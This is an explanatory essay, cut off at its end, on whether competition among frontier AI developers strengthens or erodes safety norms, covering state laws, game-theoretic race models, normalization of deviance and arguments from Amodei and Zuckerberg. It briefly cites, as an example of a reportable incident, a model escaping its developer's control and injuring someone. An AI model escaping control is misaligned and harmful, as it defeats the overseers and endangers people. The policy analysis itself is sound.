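# Whether competition among AI developers strengthens or erodes safety norms

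## What safety norms are and how rivals affect them

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors, researchers and the lead in capability. They also make public safety promises about which dangers they test for, what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and whom they allow to check. A safety norm is a practice that developers expect of one another and criticise one another for omitting, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. These norms began as voluntary promises. US states have since written parts of them into law, but the companies still decide most of what they promise. People disagree about whether competition strengthens or weakens these promises.

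The companies in question are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded nine of them in its *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; the French company Mistral; and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The group has no clear boundary, and the institute kept DeepSeek on its list although the company had no model near the top ten at the time of selection.

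### The norms and their legal status

Most of the argument concerns five norms. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. For example, it might require the developer to withhold a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found none at the other four companies. Frameworks depend on the results of pre-release testing, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model, such as with hacking or weapons, before customers can use it. Developers publish these results in a system card, along with a description of the model and its limits.

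Outside evaluation means that people who do not work for the developer test the model or review the developer's own tests. In the most intrusive form, an embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access to the developer's internal work. Incident reporting means telling the authorities when something has gone badly wrong, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone.

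Three US states have legislated on these practices. California was first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. Most of the law's duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and take in over $500 million a year (archived text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as in the rest of the country (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

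| Norm | What state law requires | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three states: adopt and publish one (Illinois from 2028) | Where to set the danger thresholds, and which safeguards to attach to them |
| Pre-release testing | California: summarise the risk assessments made under the company's own framework | Which tests to run, and what result would stop a release |
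| System card | California: publish a transparency report no later than release; a system card will do | Detail beyond the required summaries |
| Outside evaluation | California and New York: disclose whether outsiders took part. Illinois: an annual independent audit from 2028 | Outside testing of the models themselves; embedded evaluators |
| Incident reporting | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: within 72 hours | Reports of lesser incidents |

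Outside evaluation is the most contested of these norms. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, New York's bill at first required it, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's bill gained a similar clause in July 2025 and lost it before passage. Developers themselves disagree. A Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and Anthropic and other large technology companies are on opposite sides of that dispute, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Even the Illinois audit will confirm only that a company complies with its own standards, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which leaves open whether those standards are any good.

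The same is true of the California law as a whole. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning: companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and then equips public bodies to verify what they report. A company must follow the framework it has published, but it can lawfully lower its standards by rewriting that framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because its published commitments are binding until it changes them, a cautious company also has some reason to promise less.

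Coverage also has gaps, because California requires no transparency report for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and may require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a covered model.

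Federal law adds few formal requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, but CSIS describes the federal arrangement for early access as voluntary. The government can still intervene by other means. In June 2026, it used an export-control directive to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

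### Three ways a norm can change

When people say a norm has grown stronger or weaker, they may mean that it demands more or less, that firms comply with it more or less fully, or that outsiders have become better or worse at checking compliance. A change in one of these is weak evidence about the others. If a company replaces a hard promise with an easy one, for example, its compliance will probably improve even though the norm now demands less.

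Two safety norms at Anthropic moved in opposite directions in 2026. The company had once committed to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. By June it had replaced that commitment with a promise to consider a pause, subject to a competitor clause, a provision that makes a developer's obligations depend at least partly on what its rivals do. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Later in the year, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced that the company would embed evaluators from several outside organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents. That is the company's own account of its plans, but outside scrutiny did follow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration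 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on extensive access that Anthropic gave to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An assessment that considered only one of these changes would miss either the erosion or the progress.

### Two kinds of rivalry

Competitive pressure is the gain or loss in speed, sales, staff, funding or reputation that a firm expects from its rivals' actions. Much of the disagreement about its effects comes from people having different kinds of gain or loss in mind.

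Suppose a developer needs six weeks to test a new model properly, and a rival will release a comparable one in three. If the developer finishes testing, it alone loses sales and attention to the delay, while everyone benefits if the testing prevents an accident. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list such race dynamics among the factors that amplify every other risk from AI, because they create pressure to release systems before adequate testing.

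Competition for reputation, staff and customers can instead strengthen safety norms by rewarding developers for safety work. A hospital choosing between two models may pay more for the one it trusts, and a researcher with several job offers may prefer the employer whose safety promises seem sincere. But this incentive is only as strong as their interest in safety and their ability to recognise it. Customers who care mostly about price, or who can't tell a careful developer from a careless one with good publicity, give developers no reason to spend more on testing.

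Developers face both pressures at once. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The fear of losing a lead limited how much the public could learn from an outside check that Anthropic had allowed. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Pachocki suggested that each developer use such measures to set limits, and cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which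 included Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan wrote of "responding in kind" and noted that developers rarely share such data. By Kaplan's account, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's, though neither company had yet committed to a limit.

### Why firms undercut a common standard

Most of the terms for what can go wrong come from research on industry self-regulation, in which firms set standards for themselves, usually through an association.

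Much of it starts from shared reputation, where the public judges all firms in an industry by the conduct of any one of them. When spinach from one farm makes people ill, shoppers stop buying spinach from every farm. Careful growers then have a reason to care how careless ones behave, and perhaps to agree on rules for washing and testing. But shared reputation also encourages free riding, which means benefiting from what others pay for without contributing. A grower who skips the washing saves money and still benefits from the good reputation that the other growers paid to protect.

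A program meant to solve this problem can suffer from adverse selection, in which poor performers join because membership hides their performance. If restaurants could display a hygiene badge without an inspection, those with the dirtiest kitchens would gain the most from it. Moral hazard arises after joining, when members put in less effort because they already have the benefits of membership and nobody checks. A factory that has passed its only inspection, for example, has little reason to keep replacing the worn guards on its machines. An entrance test would address adverse selection, but moral hazard requires repeated inspections.

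Symbolic adoption, which can occur with or without either of these, means adopting a standard on paper without changing conduct to match, as when a building firm posts a helmet rule at the gate but lets its crews work bareheaded. Some AI companies may be doing something similar. In the Future of Life Institute's grading, the four companies without a safety framework earned a little credit for having signed general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". A commitment that a company signs but does not act on is hard to distinguish from reputational signalling, which covers any statement or action meant to make a firm look safe, whether or not it is safer.

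### Where the views part

Some hold that competition among AI developers produces a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its standards because its rivals have lowered theirs or might. Others hold that it can produce a race to the top, in which each firm raises its standards because rivals with higher ones win staff, customers or trust. Still others think the outcome depends on whether rivals share a reputation, can see each other's conduct and can punish a firm that breaks the norms.

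The last two positions rest on different assumptions about whether people distinguish between AI developers. A race to the top requires customers and staff to recognize which firms are safer, so that those firms profit from their safety. Shared reputation gives firms a motive to police one another because the public judges them as a group. Both can hold to some degree, for instance if large business customers compare developers closely while voters blame "AI" for whatever goes wrong, but the more one holds, the weaker the case for the other.

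Six questions of fact divide the three camps:

- Does a code without penalties change what firms do? The chemical industry ran such an experiment with its Responsible Care program.
- What makes rivals enforce a code on one another, as US nuclear operators came to do through their institute, INPO?
- Which way have AI developers' commitments moved, and did the conduct of rivals cause the movement? A weaker promise might also reflect a change of mind about the risk, or a technical obstacle.
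- Does criticism by a competitor make a company mend its ways, or do audiences discount it because the critic stands to gain?
- Can outsiders tell safe conduct from its appearance? If they cannot, a good reputation goes to the most persuasive company, which need not be the safest.
- What could punish a developer that breaks a shared standard? A sanction is any cost imposed on a firm for doing so, such as expulsion from an association, a higher insurance premium, a fine or a report to the regulator. Somebody must be both able and willing to impose it, and a rival that hopes to relax its own standards next year may not be willing.

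## The view that competition erodes safety norms

On this view, competition can erode safety norms even if every developer would rather be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the economic argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believed that many AI companies would prefer to keep risk closer to the level best for society, but feared that each company, acting rationally on its own, would do less about safety than all of them wanted.

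### Four premises

The first premise is that safety work takes time and money. A developer has to pay for testing and for research into a system's effects, and it may have to give up a profitable product or accept a slower one, as when a carmaker caps the speed of a self-driving car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer can also lose market share if testing causes any delay.

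The second is that the first company to succeed gains the most. It can keep its discoveries secret, win customers who will find it hard to switch, and secure scarce chips and researchers before anyone else. Askell and colleagues were unsure that this holds for AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first brings little advantage, a developer has little reason to hurry, and the argument is much weaker.

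The third premise is that much of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. A faulty brake can kill a pedestrian as well as the driver who bought the car. If a disaster costs more than the company owns, no court can make it pay the difference, so the company may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Customers can do little to correct this because they cannot inspect a large AI model.

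Finally, no company can count on its rivals to hold back. Grey and Segerie point out that coordination can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem. If one developer slows down alone, another may still release the dangerous system to the public.

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces have made failures expensive for the company that causes them. The argument that competition erodes safety therefore applies to an industry where companies do not yet bear such costs.

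### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal version of this view. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chances of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

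A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing to that rival. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it roughly that chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower does better by undercutting when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently when *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e*, up to 1, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it.

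With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would take that slim chance because losing is worth nothing to it. At enmity 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. The follower would then have to drop to 0.3 to win, which is worth no more to it than the 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) it can expect if it lets the leader win. The leader wins in both cases, so the follower makes the outcome more dangerous just by being close enough to threaten the lead.

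More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster at enmity 1, with capabilities between 0 and 1:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

When nobody knows who is ahead, each of five teams has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team's own recklessness matters only if it wins, so each of the five expects to bear the consequences less often than it would in a race between two. When everybody knows who is ahead, extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the top two. The one exception is that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

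Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, cutting corners makes less difference to who wins. Two ignorant teams would then take every precaution, and the risk would be zero. Two fully informed teams would still run a 42% risk on average, because they would sometimes discover that they were almost equally capable.

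Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams, or merging them. Askell and colleagues quote a promise in this spirit from OpenAI's charter, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A company that intended to keep this promise would have an enmity close to zero towards such a rival.

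The model shows that a race to the bottom can follow from ordinary self-interest. Its likelihood in practice depends on assumptions that later work has relaxed.

### When safety need not cost speed

In the 2013 model, a team can become safer only by reducing its chance of winning. Yet some safety work makes a product easier to sell. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. One of these firms might be a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, damaging the agency's reputation. In the model, competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits.

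The model's provider may still spend too little on safety, because the agencies get part of the benefit. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. The result is therefore good evidence that rivalry can reduce errors that customers notice, but much weaker evidence that a frontier developer would hold back a popular model because it might help someone build a weapon.

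More funding can also ease the trade-off between safety and speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between the two. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a disaster more likely if AGI arrives. The effect of giving each firm more resources depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, extra resources can improve safety because each firm can spend more on both safety and speed.

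In their model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they warn about.

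### The size of the prize

Winner-take-all is a strong assumption. Askell and colleagues thought AI development might be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. Companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them was small, but losing one round would not be final.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of harm that falls on others. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. In the model, three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the share of computing power they spend on capability research would lengthen it to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

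If Gan first removes the contest for the prize and then makes each developer bear all the danger it creates, the first step closes more than 90% of that gap in risk. Averaged over both orders of the two steps, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, the average falls to 44%.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and calculates how much the prize must matter to explain it.

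The 2013 model also assumes that no outcome is worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows catastrophe to be worse than defeat. It models two states, but the same logic applies to companies that fear for their own survival. If catastrophe looks bad enough, both sides pause. If it looks minor compared with losing, both race, most readily when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the side that is behind may race while the leader pauses, or both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other first.

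*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model of rivalry between states, in which the danger does not affect a state's decision whether to move first, because a catastrophe would ruin both sides whoever moved first. That reasoning is persuasive if a rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but if one side's pause makes the catastrophe less likely, the shared danger is a reason to pause.

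### Rivals who meet again

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. Askell and colleagues used a simpler set-up to show how the incentives might change. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each is for one developer.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | 4 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gets 1 point more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut corners and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the same structure in the usual argument for racing and disputes that racing is in anyone's interest, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

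Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. One is greater confidence that a rival will be careful. The other four are changes to the payoffs in the table: a larger gain when both developers are careful (the 3), a smaller loss from being careful alone (the 0), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (the 4), and a worse result when everyone cuts corners (the 1).

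Suppose fines or lost customers reduce the payoff of 4 to 2. A developer then does better by being careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is more than one-half. If support for a lone careful developer also raises its payoff from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to one-third. Neither change requires the developers to stop competing on anything else.

Repeated interaction can have a similar effect, because a developer that cuts corners may face retaliation later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled this with two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. The race has no end point, and each firm earns more as its own models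 improve and less as its rival's do.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to outrun safety. If the danger is low, the firms race, and if they start level, lasting restraint is not stable. If it is moderate, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. In one example with moderate danger, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to keep both firms racing.

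In this model, only danger to their own profits encourages firms to show restraint. A disaster that killed bystanders but left the firms in business would not slow them. Self-interest is therefore least likely to restrain developers when most of the harm falls on others.

Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. If a firm keeps new models hidden until release, it can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before rivals respond. When the danger is moderate, mutual restraint may then survive only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could help by revealing internal progress sooner. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), poor monitoring can keep a race going until disaster. With sufficiently precise monitoring, the firms always stop eventually, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

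This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made the race more dangerous. Teams in their model choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to reward restraint and punish haste. Today's AI industry is closer to the repeated version, since the same companies release new models several times a year. If a sudden leap put one company permanently ahead, the industry would be more like the single race.

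Whether one company's restraint spreads to others is less clear. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down when a developer credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding all of them. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit speed, so under the model, it would not slow the race.

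Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a game of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. It also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

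Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when behind, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, so the evidence that players copied their opponents is stronger. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment does not test what people do when most of the harm falls on others.

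### The view in 2026

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that "all of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives." He was speaking after Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model, and he called the company only the most striking example, because it had talked the most about safety. He also blames the companies for the incentives, arguing that they spent years stalling regulation that could have turned their voluntary promises into law.

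Another episode in the same article provides evidence both for and against this view. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the US Defense Department stopped using them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have changed little about what the government could obtain. But Anthropic gave up a powerful customer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every company always yields to competitive pressure.

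The worry extends beyond campaigners. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025. Competition between developers or states tied for the most severe, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. With practical countermeasures in place, they put the chance below 10%. These averages of opinion don't measure how often competition has led a developer to drop a precaution.

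### Small departures that become normal

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that a company may not know how much safety it is giving up, although the race models assume that it does. Their central idea, normalization of deviance, comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. It is a gradual process in which people break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and they come to regard the breach as normal.

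For years, engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. A slipping launch schedule also reversed the burden of proof, so engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe. The night before *Challenger* broke apart, some engineers argued against launching in the cold, and their superiors overruled them. Those who approved the launch sincerely believed that it was safe.

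Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift and see all of them at AI developers:

- Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success gives false reassurance, as each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next, more capable model.
- Divisions within an organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them. Several safety researchers have left AI companies saying that products had taken priority.
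- Independent oversight weakens. Developers write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

If this view is right, a company could complete every step in its safety framework while those steps gradually became less rigorous. This could happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard, so a promise never to lower it would offer little protection.

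The argument explains how drift happens better than it shows how common drift is. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters and acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. For AI developers, they mostly point to conditions like those in the disasters and do not measure a standard slipping from one model to the next.

The link to competition is also weaker than in the race models. In Barkett and colleagues' account, only the Boeing case began with a commercial rival. Airbus had announced a new aircraft, and Boeing modified an old design because that was faster and cheaper than starting again. At NASA, the pressure came from a launch schedule. A developer with no close competitor could drift in the same way if it had promised investors a release date.

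## The view that competition raises safety norms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a precaution can help a developer attract staff and customers and gain public trust, and that rivals then copy it to avoid losing their own. In the basic race model, by contrast, every precaution lowers a developer's chances of winning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, a danger he calls "very real". He argues that a careful company can counteract it by showing that a responsible practice is workable and then using "market-like forces" to spread that practice. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says people underestimate them because no one directs them.

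### Recruits, methods, customers and the press

Amodei describes hiring in the most detail. If a researcher with offers from three companies chooses Anthropic partly because of a safety practice it has adopted, Amodei asks the researcher to tell the other two why. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

Researchers who care about safety could plausibly push companies to raise their standards because their skills are scarce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper on cooperation between developers, describes "ever-growing pay packages" for leading talent. A company that would ignore a public petition may listen to twenty people it badly wants to hire, but it can offer them more money instead of improving its safety practices.

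A rival's records would be good evidence for this channel if they showed that candidates turned down its offers because it lacked a particular practice, and that it adopted the practice afterwards. If the channel works, companies that recruit from the same pool should also adopt the practice sooner than companies that don't. Amodei offers only his own recollection, and he calls the practice "X" without naming a rival that took it up. He also hears mainly from people who chose Anthropic, since those who went elsewhere for higher pay or fewer restrictions have no reason to report back to him.

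The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice. They might still adopt it, but would have little reason to keep it once they discovered their mistake.

Published research can spread a practice even if no recruit or customer cares about safety, because a technique that took one company a year to develop may take another a few weeks to copy. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei shares Anthropic's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Anthropic (2026) reports that some companies now block help with biological weapons using filters similar to its own. That similarity is weak evidence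 of copying, because several companies could have thought of a filter independently. Evidence would be stronger if a rival credited Anthropic's research or reproduced an unusual detail of the design soon after publication.

Customers could have the same effect as recruits. If a bank rejected a supplier because its model was too easy to misuse, the supplier would have a reason to fix the problem before bidding again. Evidence of this effect would include records of lost contracts and buyers paying more for better-protected models. However, one of Amodei's own examples suggests the opposite effect. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. A biologist whose legitimate question gets blocked has a reason to switch to a laxer product. Customers may therefore favor products with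 safeguards that protect them, but turn away from those that restrict them in order to protect other people.

The press can add to the pressure by comparing companies publicly, and Amodei argues that publishing detailed risk analyses helps society oversee the industry. If this pressure works, companies that compare poorly should change their practices afterwards more than companies that journalists didn't cover.

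All four channels depend on a developer going first and accepting the losses. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. For example, the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of cyber defence partners could use them. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own account of its motives and losses. If it is accurate, a developer will sometimes accept losses to be cautious, but a race to the top also requires rivals to follow.

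Some outsiders think Anthropic has influenced other developers' safety practices. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, say that Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework and that 11 others have since published their own, many modelled on Anthropic's. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) calls that strategy "deeply flawed" but lists as one argument in its favour that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

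### The cost of leading

Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company in second place can still have some influence. The case for leading therefore depends on how much extra influence first place brings and whether that justifies the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

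Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is hurrying everyone towards dangerous systems. He doubts that the precautions gained in return are worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. By November 2026 Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, while Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)).

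A company can use its lead to take more care, as Amodei says Anthropic did with Mythos. This works only while the lead lasts, and CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it matters most. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, makes a related point about Meta, whose newest model ranks among the most capable. If a strong rival can gain ground by putting speed before safeguards, a company that commits to safety risks falling behind and losing its influence.

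Imitation can also lower standards. Williams and Freund fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its retreat from pausing as an excuse to weaken their own. They welcome another change in the same revision, a clause that could raise standards. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost.

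Anthropic says it could maintain its present safeguards on its own, but that some of the stronger ones in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action. Precautions that are easy to adopt are therefore likely to spread further through example and reputation than demanding ones.

### The market argument

Mark Zuckerberg (2026), Meta's chief executive, thinks ordinary competition already rewards safety, even without a leader to set an example or an agreement to slow down. He wrote in September that people won't want to use AI agents that are "misaligned with them" and don't do what they ask, so any company that neglects alignment "will fall behind". He added that companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

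On this view, AI developers have the same incentives to make safe products as other companies do. If an AI assistant books the wrong flight, its user notices and may switch to a competitor's. If it empties somebody's bank account, the victim can sue. A company that prevents such mistakes keeps its customers and avoids damages. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly calls the choice between speed and safety a false one. Huang thinks a company should pause if it finds that its product is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

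Zuckerberg's main example is Muse, an AI agent that Meta says it held back for several months to make it safer and more secure. *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he stressed Meta did this without first calling on its rivals to do the same. He says companies can also voluntarily hire independent evaluators, as Meta does in several areas. If he is right, rivals have little need to agree on a slower pace. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that plaintiffs now use the same reasoning in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals.

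Like Tsoy's model, the argument is strong for faults that users notice and much weaker for rare catastrophes. An AI model with a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic may serve millions of customers well for years, and most of the eventual victims would never have been customers. Zuckerberg's first incentive also rewards developers for building agents that do what the customer asks, which is dangerous when the customer is a terrorist.

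Liability could fill the gap, since victims can sue whether or not they were customers, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million. If it considers only its own money, it will refuse to spend $1 billion to eliminate the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring frontier AI, notes that many developers are start-ups running enormous losses, which leaves them with even less to lose. Amodei also thinks liability alone can't ensure safety and wants regulation as well.

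### Vogel's California effect

A company that already meets a strict standard can ask the government to require its rivals to meet it too. In *Trading up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called the resulting upward pressure on standards the "California effect", after the state that led the US on car emissions.

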